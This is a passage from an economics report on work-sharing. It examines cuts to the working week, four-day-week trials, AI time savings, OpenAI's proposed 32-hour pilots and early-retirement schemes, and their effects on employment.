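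That change was small, however, since a 20% cut in the hours beyond 40 takes only 48 minutes off a 44-hour week. The result suggests that firms can absorb a small reduction without hiring, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a cut to 32 hours with a matching pay cut.

Batut and colleagues combined five European reforms to get an estimate that depends less on the circumstances of any one country. Their data cover 32 industries in 23 countries from 1995 to 2007. In each reforming country, they compared industries where many people had worked longer than the new limit with industries where few had.

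| Country | Year the cut took effect | Standard week | Employees affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1997–98 | 44 to 40 hours | over 60% |
| Italy | 1998 | 48 to 40 hours | 18% |
| France | 2000 | 39 to 35 hours | 80% |
| Belgium | 2002 | 40 to 38 hours | 33% |
| Slovenia | 2003 | 42 to 40 hours | 21% |

Italy's cut to the legal working week was the largest, but most Italian collective agreements had already set a week much shorter than 48 hours. The size of a legal cut is therefore a poor guide to how much working hours fall.

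In the more affected industries, average hours fell by 1.3% relative to the others. Employment fell by 2.3%, whereas it would have risen by about 1.3% if firms had shared out all the freed work. The fall in employment could be due to chance, but the estimate is precise enough to reject full work-sharing. Total hours fell by 3.6%.

These are differences between industries in the same country, so they leave out anything that affects all industries equally. For example, if a shorter week led people across the economy to spend more, the comparison would miss the resulting jobs. Batut and colleagues also exclude health care and education, where a shorter week might lead to more hiring because hospitals have to staff their wards day and night.

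Some reviews are more optimistic. *Working less for more* (Hanbury, 2023) reviews 14 studies of economic effects and concludes that shorter hours appear to have a small positive effect on employment. It predates the latest French research, which shows why a reform can seem harmless to employment even when the cut in hours destroys jobs.

### The French 35-hour week and its subsidies

France cut its working week from 39 hours to 35. The government announced the change in 1998 and made it compulsory in 2000 for firms with more than 20 employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. Keeping weekly pay the same under the shorter week raises hourly pay by 11.4%. To offset some of this increase, the government cut payroll taxes for firms that adopted the shorter week, with the largest cuts for low-paid staff.

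Early studies found little change in the number of jobs. Estevão and Sá (2008), in *The 35-hour workweek in France*, compared employees of large and small firms before and after the 35-hour law. The law did not affect total employment, but more people changed jobs because firms let go of workers who had become more expensive. Matthieu Chemin and Étienne Wasmer studied Alsace-Moselle, where hours fell by less than in the rest of France for historical reasons. According to Asai and colleagues, Chemin and Wasmer found similar employment trends in both areas. Another team found that firms that switched to the shorter week early gained jobs, but attributed the gains to lower payroll taxes.

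An unchanged number of jobs could mean that neither the shorter week nor the tax cuts had any effect, or that their effects cancelled out. Carry, Montialoux and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity*. They first compared firms with 22 to 48 employees, which had to switch to the shorter week in 2000, with firms with 10 to 18 employees, which had two more years. They then compared firms of similar size that differed in pay and working hours. A firm with many well-paid full-time staff had to cut a lot of hours and received little tax relief, while a firm with many low-paid part-timers had few hours to cut and could receive more relief per hour. If employment falls in the first kind of firm but not in the second, the hours cut is the more likely cause.

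| Effect of making firms switch | Shorter week with tax cuts | Shorter week alone |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | no change | −4% |
| Total hours | −6% | −9.5% |
| Output (value added) | −1% | −1.6% |

These figures are averages for all the firms that had to switch to a 35-hour week, including those that would have switched anyway and those that had not switched by 2001. The law raised the share of firms with a 35-hour week by only about 35 percentage points. Among firms that switched because of the law, the shorter week would have reduced employment by roughly 11% without the tax cuts.

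The method assumes that the effects grow in proportion to a firm's share of full-time staff and its expected tax relief. Carry and colleagues found similar results when they relaxed that assumption. They also compared local labour markets, which let them include large firms, new firms and people who moved between employers. This comparison showed job losses consistent with the firm-level estimates.

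Saving jobs this way was expensive. The tax cuts cost 63% of a year's gross pay for each job saved, or €15,750 for a job that pays €25,000, before subtracting savings on unemployment benefits. The same tax cuts without a shorter week would have raised employment, according to the study's estimates. France in effect gave up those extra jobs for more free time, which may be a reasonable exchange but is different from creating jobs by sharing work.

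The effects also differed by skill. *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks* (2026), a research summary by Roussille, Carry and colleagues, reports that firms hired enough extra managers and professionals to make up for their shorter hours, and that these employees' earnings did not change. This runs against the common fear that a shortage of skilled people would prevent firms from sharing skilled work. Lower-skilled workers lost both jobs and earnings, even though the tax cuts favoured the low-paid, so the French reform did little for many of the people most likely to be unemployed.

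The official forecasts of job creation were too high. *The Effects of reducing working hours on Employment* attributes much of the error to the assumption that actual hours would fall as much as the legal week. In the firms that Carry and colleagues studied, the law reduced the average week by about two hours relative to the smaller firms.

Of the 11 reforms since 1983 that Carry and colleagues list, only the French and Belgian ones came with subsidies, in the form of payroll tax cuts. Colombia, Chile and Mexico have adopted shorter weeks at unchanged pay since 2021 without such subsidies. *Can a Shorter Workweek Induce Higher Employment?*, a theoretical paper, finds that a shorter week combined with a subsidy could raise employment, but that the long-run effect is uncertain and output may fall.

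### Short-time work in a recession

*Short-time work* is a temporary cut in hours during which public funds replace part of the lost pay. Canada has such a scheme, which the French research institute IRES (2001) describes as modelled on German and American ones.

Suppose a recession reduces the example firm's orders by a fifth. The firm could dismiss 20 people, or put all 100 on 32 hours and pay them for 32. At €20 an hour, either choice saves it €16,000 a week in wages. If unemployment insurance replaces 60% of lost pay, it pays out the same total either way: €480 a week to each of 20 people, or €96 to each of 100. But under short-time work nobody loses a job, and the firm still has its trained staff when orders recover.

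Hourly pay stays the same, so this cut in hours gives the firm no reason to sell less or buy machines. The lump-of-labour assumption is also roughly true for a while, because the firm has a limited number of orders and more workers than it needs to fill them.

The scheme becomes less attractive the longer it lasts. With fixed costs of €200 a week per person, keeping 100 people instead of 80 costs the firm an extra €4,000 a week. That may be worth paying for six months to avoid recruiting and training 20 people again, but not if the orders never return. Public money would then support jobs in a shrinking firm whose employees might do better elsewhere. For this reason David Gray, an economist at the University of Ottawa, recommended that Canada's scheme focus on temporary layoffs and leave structural unemployment to other policies, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Work Sharing program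 should focus on alleviating hardship of partial, temporary layoffs* (2000).

A lasting fall in the demand for labour would call for a permanent cut in hours, not a temporary one until demand recovers. Suppose software allows the firm to produce its old output in 3,200 hours. A 32-hour week at the old weekly pay would keep all 100 people in work and leave the payroll at €80,000 a week. But the firm could dismiss 20 people and keep the other 80 on 40 hours for €64,000. The shorter week would therefore cost 25% more than dismissing 20 people, the same difference as when the aim was to create jobs.

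The cost would be easier to bear if the week shrank in steps and employees gave up each year's pay rise in exchange. German unions also cut hours in steps, but their members did not give up all of their pay rises, since their monthly pay kept pace with pay in industries that had not shortened the week.

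## Can people produce as much in 32 hours as in 40?

People have to produce 25% more per hour to get as much done in 32 hours as in 40. Some offices seem to have achieved most or all of that increase by reorganising their work. But the employers in the big four-day week trials volunteered, and few of the trials measured output. Output per hour also rose where governments shortened the week by law, though not by enough to make up for all the lost time.

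### Where the extra output could come from

Tired people work slowly and make mistakes that someone has to correct, so a shorter week can make each hour more productive. This gain stops once people are rested. Someone who isn't tired by a 36-hour week won't work any faster in a 32-hour one.

Offices can also waste less time. Suppose an office worker spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on useful work and the other ten in meetings or waiting for colleagues. If her firm gets rid of eight of those ten hours, she can do the same useful work in 32. A further cut to 24 hours could not work the same way, because only two wasted hours are left. If the firm instead kept the 40-hour week and she spent the eight saved hours on useful work, her output would rise by 27%. But the shorter week gives staff a reason to point out which meetings are useless, because they get Friday off in return.

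An employer that offers a day off may also keep its staff longer, which gives it a more experienced workforce and saves on recruitment and training. Part of this gain comes at the expense of other employers, so it would shrink if they all offered the same. Finally, people may work harder and skip their breaks, which raises output but can cancel the benefit of the extra rest.

None of this helps much in jobs that require someone to be present. A bus that runs 16 hours every day needs 2.8 drivers on a 40-hour week and 3.5 on a 32-hour week. A rested driver has fewer accidents and takes fewer sick days, but doesn't complete the route any faster. A nurse can save time on paperwork, but somebody still has to be on the ward at night. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* on the largest four-day week study, one reviewer seriously doubted that "working smarter" could make up for losing eight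 hours a week, and expected it to have very little effect in health care.

### What munitions workers produced

The most detailed figures on hours and output come from British munitions factories in the First World War, where some people worked more than 70 hours a week. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, analysed records government investigators collected there. The main set has 122 weekly observations of about 210 workers, mostly women, in four groups. Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. Most of the workers earned piece rates, so the factories counted what they made, and the workers did not know that anyone would study the figures.

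Output was proportional to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. People who worked 70 hours produced hardly more than people who worked 56. Working on Sunday instead of resting also lowered output by about 10% for the same weekly hours, so 48 hours over six days produced slightly more than 70 over seven.

Output can be written as a × H^δ, where H is weekly hours and a is a constant. If δ is 0, shorter hours don't reduce output, and if δ is 1, output falls in proportion to hours. Pencavel cites the economist Edward Denison's 1962 conjecture that δ was about 0 for a 49-hour week and about 0.6 for a 40-hour week. The munitions records also give a δ of about 0 at 49 hours, but a δ of 1 for shorter weeks.

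| Value of δ | Output in 32 hours, if 40 hours give 100 | Rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 87 | 9% |
| 1 | 80 | none |

This is why famous early experiments are little guide to a 32-hour week. When William Mather cut the week at his Salford ironworks from 53 hours to 48 in 1893, he judged it a success, but the last hours of the 53-hour week had produced very little.

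The munitions figures have their own weaknesses. Many of the short weeks fell around holidays or resulted from material shortages, so they interrupted a routine of long hours. Mental work may also tire people sooner than turning shell parts does. And nobody redesigned the job to fit into less time, so the study is mainly a test of fatigue. It suggests that rest alone won't make up for a cut from 40 hours to 32. Most of the gain would have to come from reorganising work, and the evidence on whether it can must come from workplaces that have tried.

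### What the trials measured

The largest study is *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025). *The Results Are In* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) reports on the British pilot of 2022. Fan and Schor's team also surveyed the employees in that pilot, so the two studies are not independent. *Going Public* (Haraldsson and Kellam, 2021) describes two public-sector trials in Iceland, and *Reports showcase four-day week performance* (University of Salford, 2025) summarises the results from South Cambridgeshire, an English district council. Employees in all these trials kept their full pay.

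| Trial | Participants | Weekly hours | Comparison | Evidence on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six countries | 141 organisations, 2,896 employees | 39.2 to 34.0 | 12 companies that kept their hours | Employees' ratings of their own ability to work |
| Britain, 2022 | 61 organisations, about 2,900 employees | Each chose its own "meaningful" cut | None | Company revenue |
| Iceland, from 2015 | Over 2,500 public employees | 40 to 35 or 36 | One office at the start | Workplaces' service records |
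| South Cambridgeshire, from 2023 | One council | Cut of 15% to 20% | The council's earlier record | 24 service indicators |

Hours in the six-country study fell by about 13%, not the 20% that a cut from 40 hours to 32 would mean. Keeping output constant after a 13% cut takes a rise of about 15% in hourly productivity. According to Soon's *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?*, which goes through the study's figures, only 82% of the companies offered a standard four-day week. Hours hardly changed in the 12 comparison companies, which had about 290 employees.

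After six months, employees in the trial companies reported less burnout, higher job satisfaction and better mental and physical health. Stress also fell, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, although Fan had wondered whether people would rush to fit in their work and end up worse off. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of trials at full pay, also found significant gains in work–life balance in all 11 studies that measured it, and in general health and wellbeing in seven of 12, with no study finding a significant deterioration.

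It is less clear whether the companies produced as much as before. Their managers chose to join, and spent time before the trial reorganising the work. The journal rejected the first version of the paper in March 2024, largely because it had no comparison group, but reconsidered after an appeal. The published version includes a comparison group, which deals with the most serious objection, but nobody assigned companies to the two groups at random. Soon's figures also imply that about 58% of employees in the trial companies answered both surveys, compared with 34% in the comparison companies.

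The reviewers also pointed out that employees who want to keep their day off have a reason to report that all is well. In addition, the first version did not say whether companies had hired extra staff. If they had, unchanged output would not mean that anyone had become more productive.

The British pilot comes closer to measuring output, but its measure is still poor. The campaign groups that recruited the organisations gave them two months of workshops and coaching. The participants kept such different records that Lewis and colleagues had no common measure of productivity, so they used revenue. Among the organisations that supplied figures, revenue rose by an average of 1.4% over the six months, weighted by size. British inflation reached about 11% that autumn, so a firm could have sold somewhat less than before and still taken in 1.4% more. The report also gives a 35% rise compared with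 the same months of earlier years. That includes ordinary growth and probably some recovery from the pandemic, and without a comparison group no one can tell how much of it was due to shorter hours.

A better argument for the pilot is that 56 of the 61 organisations chose to continue. A year later, at least 54 still had the policy and 31 had made it permanent, according to Autonomy's *Making It Stick* (2024). Managers can see their own accounts and would not keep a scheme that was ruining their organisation, but they may accept slightly lower output in exchange for keeping their staff. Staff departures fell by 57% during the pilot, which is valuable to a firm that struggles to recruit.

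Iceland's trials cut the working week by four or five hours, though they are often called trials of a four-day week. To match the output of a 40-hour week, people would have to produce 11% to 14% more per hour. Reykjavik began with 66 people in two workplaces, chosen because their staff were under great stress, and kept a third office on its old hours for comparison. As the trial grew, workplaces could apply to join, but each had to explain how it would maintain its service, so those that saw no way to do so had little reason to apply.

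The participants eventually included playschools, police and hospital staff. Haraldsson and Kellam conclude that services and productivity held up or improved in most workplaces. One of the publishers of their report, the association Alda, has campaigned for shorter hours since 2011, but some of the underlying records are reasonably objective. For example, a contact centre on shorter hours answered 93% of its calls, while one on normal hours answered 85%, according to Government Transformation's *Public sector trials 4-day week successfully in Iceland*. This gap is evidence for shorter hours only if the two centres answered similar shares of calls before the hours were cut.

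### A council that counted

South Cambridgeshire has the best output data of the four, because the council records how quickly its staff answer calls, decide planning applications and repair council houses. Of 24 indicators, 21 improved or stayed the same over 27 months. The Productivity Institute's *Local government* (2026) lists rent collection and the time taken to re-let empty homes among those that got worse. The universities that did the analysis say that without the effects of Covid, every indicator held up or improved. In a survey, however, residents noticed a decline in three services and no significant difference in nine.

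The evaluation was more open than most. According to South Cambridgeshire District Council's *Independent analysis of the trial*, the universities of Salford and Cambridge offered to do the first analysis for free, and the council checked their drafts and published the correspondence. But even good indicators leave the size of the productivity gain uncertain. The University of Salford says staff were expected to do their work in about 80% of their hours, which implies a gain of 25%, while The Productivity Institute says 85%, which implies a gain of 18%.

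Recruitment also makes the trial's results harder to interpret. Before the trial, the council filled only about eight in ten of the jobs it advertised, because private firms nearby paid more. A team with ten posts and two vacancies works 320 hours a week when its eight people are on 40 hours. Ten people on 32 hours work the same total. If the day off fills the two vacancies, the team can deliver the same service without anybody producing more per hour. The real effect was smaller than in this example because agency workers had covered many of the council's gaps, but replacing them with permanent staff accounted for most of the yearly saving of £399,263.

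This is a good reason for the council to keep the scheme, which it voted to make permanent in July 2025. Other councils could copy its methods, such as phoning instead of writing emails or keeping a shared list of tasks, but they could not all match its recruitment, because some of the new staff would otherwise have worked for somebody else. *Lambeth to review potential for four-day week trial* (Lepone, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the London borough was due to consider its own trial.

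### From volunteers to a law

Portugal's move to a 40-hour week provides a test of whether results from volunteers apply to everyone else. In 1990 the government, unions and employers agreed to reduce the week to 40 hours by 1995 through collective bargaining. Some industries did so, but most had not when the government imposed the 40-hour week by law in 1996. Asai and colleagues could therefore study both the industries that cut hours by agreement and those that the law forced to.

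In firms that cut hours early by agreement, output per hour rose as much as hourly pay, and neither sales nor employment fell. In the firms that waited for the law, hours fell by about 6%. Output per hour, measured as sales per hour worked, rose by 4.4%, less than the rise of about 6% in hourly pay. Sales fell by about 4% and employment by 2%.

The early firms were already more productive, and Asai and colleagues think that firms with the least to lose were the most likely to agree to a shorter week. Looking at the early firms alone would have suggested that firms lost nothing by shortening the week. Firms in the four-day week trials also chose whether to take part, so their results are probably close to the best that a law could achieve.

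The French results look more favourable to a law, but they don't show that people worked faster. Carry and colleagues' estimates for the 35-hour week without its tax cuts imply that output per hour rose by almost 9%. But lower-skilled workers lost jobs, and the average rises when the least productive people leave, even if nobody else speeds up. Firms may also have bought more machines. In Portugal, productivity rose most in industries that use a lot of machinery, although it also rose in other industries.

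Under a voluntary scheme, a supplier that closes on Fridays may lose customers who need it that day. A law reduces that risk if the customers close too. It may also lead firms that would never have volunteered to discover that they can do without many of their meetings. But Portugal and France each took four hours off the week. Going from 40 to 32 takes off eight, and firms would make the easiest savings first, so the second four hours would be harder to make up.

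### Is AI shortening the week already?

AI could make up for the lost hours by doing part of the work. To free a whole day, it would have to save each person eight of their 40 hours a week.

Workers surveyed in 2024 reported a much smaller saving. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, asked American workers how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI. Those who had used it reported saving an average of 5.4% of their hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who did not use AI, the saving was 1.4%, or about half an hour.

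Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their time. Most said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than one in ten said they took more breaks or leisure. The records show no effect on hours, and the estimates rule out a change of more than about 1%.

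AI can even lengthen the working day. Ranganathan and Ye (2026) spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees for *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. Staff who used AI worked faster, took on tasks that had belonged to other people, and worked across more hours of the day, often without being asked. The study covers one company in an industry unusually keen on AI, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

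AI tools have improved a great deal since 2024 and probably save more time now, but the reason they didn't shorten the working week still applies. Unless someone changes her contract, an employee on 40 hours a week who finishes her work by Thursday evening still has to work on Friday, and her employer will usually have something else for her to do.

### What OpenAI's pilots would have to measure

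OpenAI's proposed 32-hour pilots are a way to change employment contracts, provided that output and service hold steady. It is hard to say what output should be compared with.

Imagine an insurance company that gives its claims clerks AI software and a 32-hour week at the same time. These are the numbers of claims a clerk settles in a week, with invented figures:

| | 40 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
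| Old software | 100 | 88 |
| AI software | 125 | 110 |

The company's output would rise from 100 claims to 110, and it could declare the pilot a success. With the AI software, though, each clerk settles 15 fewer claims than in a 40-hour week. That may be a fair bargain, since the clerks get a day off and the company still settles more claims than it used to. But a competitor that buys the same software and keeps the 40-hour week settles 125 claims for the same weekly pay. The first company's labour cost per claim is 14% higher, so it may not keep the shorter week for long.

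To separate the effect of the shorter week from that of the AI software, the company would need teams that get the software but keep their old hours. It could give every team the software in January, draw lots to decide which half starts the 32-hour week immediately, and let the other half follow a year later. No team would have a reason to refuse, because all of them would eventually get the day off. A full year also lets the company compare the same seasons, which a six-month trial does not.

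The company would have to track appeals and corrections as well as count claims, because clerks in a hurry might reject difficult claims or make more mistakes. It would also need to record actual working hours, including time spent answering emails on the day off, and any new recruits, agency staff or contractors. Average waiting times can hide long waits on Fridays, so it should check service on each day of the week. Managers should also decide in advance which measures to use and how far each may fall, since with 24 indicators a few will get better and a few worse by chance alone.

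OpenAI also suggests that employees could save up the freed hours as paid leave. Eight hours a week over 46 working weeks come to 46 extra days off a year, or about nine weeks. Taking nine weeks off at once gives employees a different kind of rest from having every Friday off and leaves employers with a different gap to fill, so a pilot of one arrangement would not show whether the other works.

A lack of money may limit how many employers try a 32-hour week. OpenAI is offering grants of up to $100,000, plus credit for using its models, for research on its policy ideas in general. A grant of that size could pay for a careful evaluation, but it would do little to compensate a large employer whose output fell.

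However a pilot is designed, keeping service constant will be hard in jobs that require someone to be present. TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week* reports that the same paper recommends childcare, elder care and health care as new careers for people displaced by AI. A care home could keep its service constant in a 32-hour pilot, but it would need a quarter more carers if someone has to be with the residents for as many hours as before.

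## What happens to older and younger workers when people retire earlier?

In the 1970s and 1980s several European governments also tried to share out work by paying older people to stop working, partly in the hope that unemployed young people would take their places. Many did stop, but economists who looked for a rise in youth employment did not find one. Within a single firm, however, one person's retirement can decide whether a colleague is promoted or keeps a job, especially if the firm is shrinking.

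### Britain's Job Release Scheme

Under Britain's Job Release Scheme, which began in 1977, a man of 64 or a woman of 59 could leave work a year before the pension age and draw a weekly allowance. They had to promise not to take other work, and their employer had to hire someone from the unemployment register. A minister told Parliament that this was "not, however, an early retirement scheme but an employment measure", according to Hansard (1982), the official record of debates.

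New technology was already part of the argument in February 1979, when a member of Parliament wanted a lower pension age for men, partly because of "the rapid development of microcomputer technology" (quoted in Banks, Blundell and colleagues, 2010, *Releasing Jobs for the Young?*). The government preferred the Job Release Scheme because it was smaller. It expected 70,000 men aged 62 to 64 to join in a year, at a gross cost of £115 million, whereas Hansard gives £1,330 million for lowering the men's pension age to 62. Hansard also records that when ministers later raised the scheme's entry age for men back to 64, they put the net saving at about half the gross saving. They evidently expected the scheme to recover much of its cost, presumably through lower unemployment benefits and extra tax.

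The allowance was the same for everyone, about 40% above the basic state pension and 70% above unemployment benefit. It therefore appealed mainly to low earners and to people who could add a pension from their employer. By February 1979 officials had accepted 46,128 applications, according to Hansard (1979).

The government changed the entry age for men several times before it closed the scheme to new applicants in 1988. Banks and colleagues used these changes to compare men who could join with men who were slightly too young. They estimate that eligibility lowered employment among men aged 62 to 64 by 3.6 percentage points, from 44%. This estimate assumes that the job prospects of 61-year-olds and 62-year-olds would have changed in the same way without the scheme. Employment did not measurably recover when the government narrowed the scheme, so the recession may explain some of the fall.

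Banks and colleagues found no gain for young people from the scheme. Unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds rose as the scheme grew and began to fall when it shrank. But ministers expanded the scheme because unemployment was rising, so this pattern doesn't show that it did harm. The scheme could also have affected all young people, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

A modest benefit would also have been hard to detect. Britain had roughly four million people in their early twenties. If all 70,000 expected vacancies had gone to them, the share of the age group out of work would have fallen by less than two percentage points. The true effect was probably smaller, because some employers would have hired someone anyway. When officials costed a general pension age of 60 for men, they assumed that people who would otherwise be unemployed would fill 75% of the vacated jobs. Researchers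 at the Institute for Fiscal Studies assumed 50%, and neither figure was based on observing what employers did.

### Youth employment in twelve countries

Other governments went further. In 1981 the French prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, asked workers in Lille to retire at 55 "in order to provide jobs for your sons and daughters". In *Introduction and Summary*, the opening chapter of a study of 12 rich countries, Gruber, Milligan and Wise (2010) examine what followed such reforms. The changes below are in percentage points, and "young" means aged 20 to 24.

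| Reform | Employment of older people | Youth employment | Youth unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1972–76: full pension from 63 for men and 60 for women | −7 | −2 | +1.7 |
| Denmark, 1978–83: early retirement benefit | −23 (men aged 61 to 65) | −4 | +4 |
| France, 1971–93: several steps towards retirement at 60 | −21 | fell by about as much | rose |

Youth employment would have risen if young people had taken the vacated jobs and nothing else had changed, but the oil crises of 1973 and 1979 hit workers of all ages. Gruber and colleagues still find no benefit to the young after adjusting for output per head, economic growth and the share of manufacturing, though such adjustments can't remove every effect of a recession.

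They also call the Danish reform a natural experiment, arguing that youth unemployment had hardly changed since 1975 and so is unlikely to have prompted it. Yet they quote the Danish labour minister, who said of the reform in 1978 that youth unemployment was perhaps the most serious problem of the day. If the government acted because it expected young people's prospects to worsen, the reform could have helped them more than the figures show.

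France and Britain make a better comparison, since the same international shocks hit both. Employment among men in their early sixties fell in both countries until 1983. That year France lowered its pension age from 65 to 60, and by 2000 only 14% of Frenchmen aged 60 to 64 were working, while the British figure had stayed near 50% for most of that period. Youth unemployment still followed a similar path in both countries and has, if anything, been higher in France.

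The later rise in older people's employment supports the same conclusion. From the start of that rise in each of the 12 countries, employment of 55- to 64-year-olds increased by an average of 8.1 points after adjustment. Youth employment rose by 4.7 points and youth unemployment fell by 2.6. Governments did not curb early retirement to help the young, so this comparison avoids the problem of motive.

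After adjusting for economic conditions, Gruber and colleagues estimate that when older people's employment rises by one point, youth employment rises by 0.5 to 0.9 points. Older workers are unlikely to create that many jobs for the young. More likely, both groups do well when employers are hiring, and the adjustments miss part of this effect. The national evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that young workers simply replace older ones who retire, but it doesn't show that later retirement helps the young.

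### What happened inside Italian firms

The best evidence on how retirement affects co-workers, which national figures can't show, comes from an Italian reform that made people retire later. In December 2011, during a debt crisis, Italy raised the number of years of contributions needed for an early pension by up to six, with about a month's notice. Employees who had been about to retire had to wait. About 100,000 people had already agreed to leave their jobs because they expected a pension, and the government had to rescue them with special rules.

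Nobody had planned for the reform, so researchers could compare firms where many people had to postpone retirement with firms where few did. Three papers from 2021 made this comparison and found different results: *In medio stat victus* (Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen), *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets* (Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues), and *Workforce Aging, Pension Reforms, and Firm Outcomes* (Carta, D'Amuri and von Wachter).

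| Study | Firms | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Boeri and colleagues | More than 15 employees | For every ten people who had to stay, seven fewer middle-aged and two fewer young employees |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 10 to 200 employees | For each year of delay, younger colleagues' wage growth fell by 2.5%, layoffs rose by 10% and hiring fell by 2% |
| Carta and colleagues | 50 or more employees | A 10% rise in older workers led to 1.8% more young and 1.3% more middle-aged employees |

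The 2.5% is a fraction of wage growth, not of wages, so pay that would have grown by 2% a year would grow by 1.95% instead. In firms that had been shrinking before the reform, wage growth fell by 8%, while in growing firms the effect was about zero. Colleagues' promotions slowed only when the person who stayed held a higher position than they did.

Bianchi and colleagues also found that coworkers aged 55 or over who were not yet close to retirement lost the most, up to €2,951 over four years, compared with €718 for younger workers. These older workers had been next in line at firms that promote partly by seniority.

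Boeri and colleagues report more severe effects, but their estimate probably includes some decline that was already under way. Firms that stop hiring end up with an older workforce, so the reform affected firms that had been cutting staff since 2009. The researchers tried to correct for this by using local death rates among older workers to predict each firm's share of older staff. Their estimate still grows to about two jobs lost over three years for each person who had to stay, which is a lot to attribute to one late retirement. They also say that the affected firms would have cut jobs without the reform.

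Carta and colleagues examined larger firms and found that output and labour costs grew in line with employment. They attribute the disagreement with Boeri and colleagues mainly to measurement. They compared the number of postponed retirements with a firm's whole workforce, and consider this a better guide to the size of the shock than the number of older workers it already employed. Firms' finances may also matter, because many Italian firms could not borrow in 2012, and a Dutch study cited by Carta and colleagues found that later retirement reduced the employment of younger workers mostly in firms short of cash.

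*Crowded Career Ladders?* (Badalyan, 2025) finds that older workers who stay on crowd out colleagues in the same kind of job, but colleagues in other jobs can benefit from their knowledge. For example, an experienced toolmaker who stays may block another toolmaker's promotion but also keep several assemblers busy.

Boeri and colleagues express the two effects in a formula. Let *L* be the firm's total labour, *f* the function that turns labour into output, and *g* the function that combines workers of different ages into *L*. When one more older worker stays, the value of an extra young worker changes by

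f″(L) × g₁ × g₃ + f′(L) × g₁₃

Here g₁ and g₃ measure how much a young worker and an older worker each add to total labour, and g₁₃ measures how much an older worker raises a young worker's contribution. The first term is negative because more people share the same machines and customers. The second term is positive if the older worker makes the young one more useful. With fixed wages, an additional older worker leads the firm to hire fewer young people if the first term is larger in size, and more if the second is.

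### From one firm to the whole economy

Suppose the 62-year-old head of an insurance company's claims department retires. Her deputy takes her job, a senior clerk becomes deputy, and the company hires a school leaver. If she stays, all three have to wait. A growing company could open a second department and promote the deputy to run it even if she stayed, but a shrinking company would have no such opening.

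When an older worker stays in her job, a school leaver who isn't hired there can still find work with another employer. The older worker also goes on spending a full salary and paying contributions. If she and many others retire early, contributions on everybody else's wages may have to rise, which makes hiring more expensive even at firms where nobody has retired. Wages also adjust over the years, even if they are fixed for now. National figures include all these effects, but a comparison of Italian firms leaves out those that all the firms share, as the comparison of European industries after cuts in the working week did. It can therefore show fewer jobs in one firm without showing that the country has fewer jobs.

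In a slump the losses can spread beyond the firm, because other employers aren't hiring either. Boeri and colleagues cite research by Marco Bertoni and Giorgio Brunello on Italian provinces, which found that older workers crowded out the young after the reform. Carta and colleagues interpret that result as applying only to downturns. Their interpretation fits the Italian evidence, since the reform came just before a deep recession, and it doesn't contradict long-run national figures.

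Early retirement is most likely to help younger colleagues when a firm is cutting staff and has few other ways to do it. Employers often use it where the law makes dismissals difficult. Even in these firms, the main beneficiaries would probably be middle-aged people who already have jobs. Young people looking for a first job in an AI-exposed occupation would gain less, because a firm that no longer needs the retiree's work may leave the post empty.

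Older workers hold more of the senior posts than they used to. Bianchi and Paradisi (2026), in *The Age Divide in the American Workplace*, report that the gap in management jobs between Americans over 50 and those under 30 has widened substantially. This makes it more plausible that older workers block younger workers' promotions in the United States too. But American employers can dismiss people more easily than Italian employers could in 2012, so the Italian estimates may not apply there.

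### Are older workers already leaving AI-exposed jobs?

Some older people may leave work early without any policy to encourage them. Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, tested this with the Current Population Survey, which the American government uses to measure unemployment. Participants give monthly interviews for four months, stop for eight, then resume for another four. Sanzenbacher checked whether workers aged 55 and over who had a job in their fourth interview still had one a year later, in their last.

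His sample covers people first observed between January 2014 and April 2025. He left out those whose second observation came during the worst of the pandemic, and those whose year between observations included the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Each occupation has an exposure score from 0 to 100, which combines three earlier measures: the share of tasks that language models could speed up by more than half, the share suitable for machine learning, and the human abilities that AI can imitate. Web designers score 100 and orderlies 4. Workers in high-scoring jobs could become either redundant or more productive.

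Before ChatGPT launched, older workers in jobs more exposed to AI were less likely to leave work. After adjusting for education, pay and other characteristics, an exposure score one standard deviation (18 points) higher was associated with a yearly exit rate 0.55 percentage points lower. Since the launch, most of that gap has closed, as the exit rate associated with the higher score has risen by 0.50 points relative to the lower one.

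More than half of that increase, 0.28 points, is people who are unemployed and looking for work. The share who say they have retired rose by only 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. Newspapers have described older employees who retire rather than learn to use AI, and Sanzenbacher's column *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned* cites one such story as a reason for his study. Some workers do retire for this reason, but there is no evidence in the survey that many do.

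Sanzenbacher also predicts the share of older workers in particular jobs who stop working within a year:

| Occupation | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

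These figures are predictions from the model, not observed exit rates for each job, and they include only the change associated with AI exposure. The increase for programmers is more than a quarter, but they are still less likely to stop working than painters, whose jobs are harder on the body and pay less.

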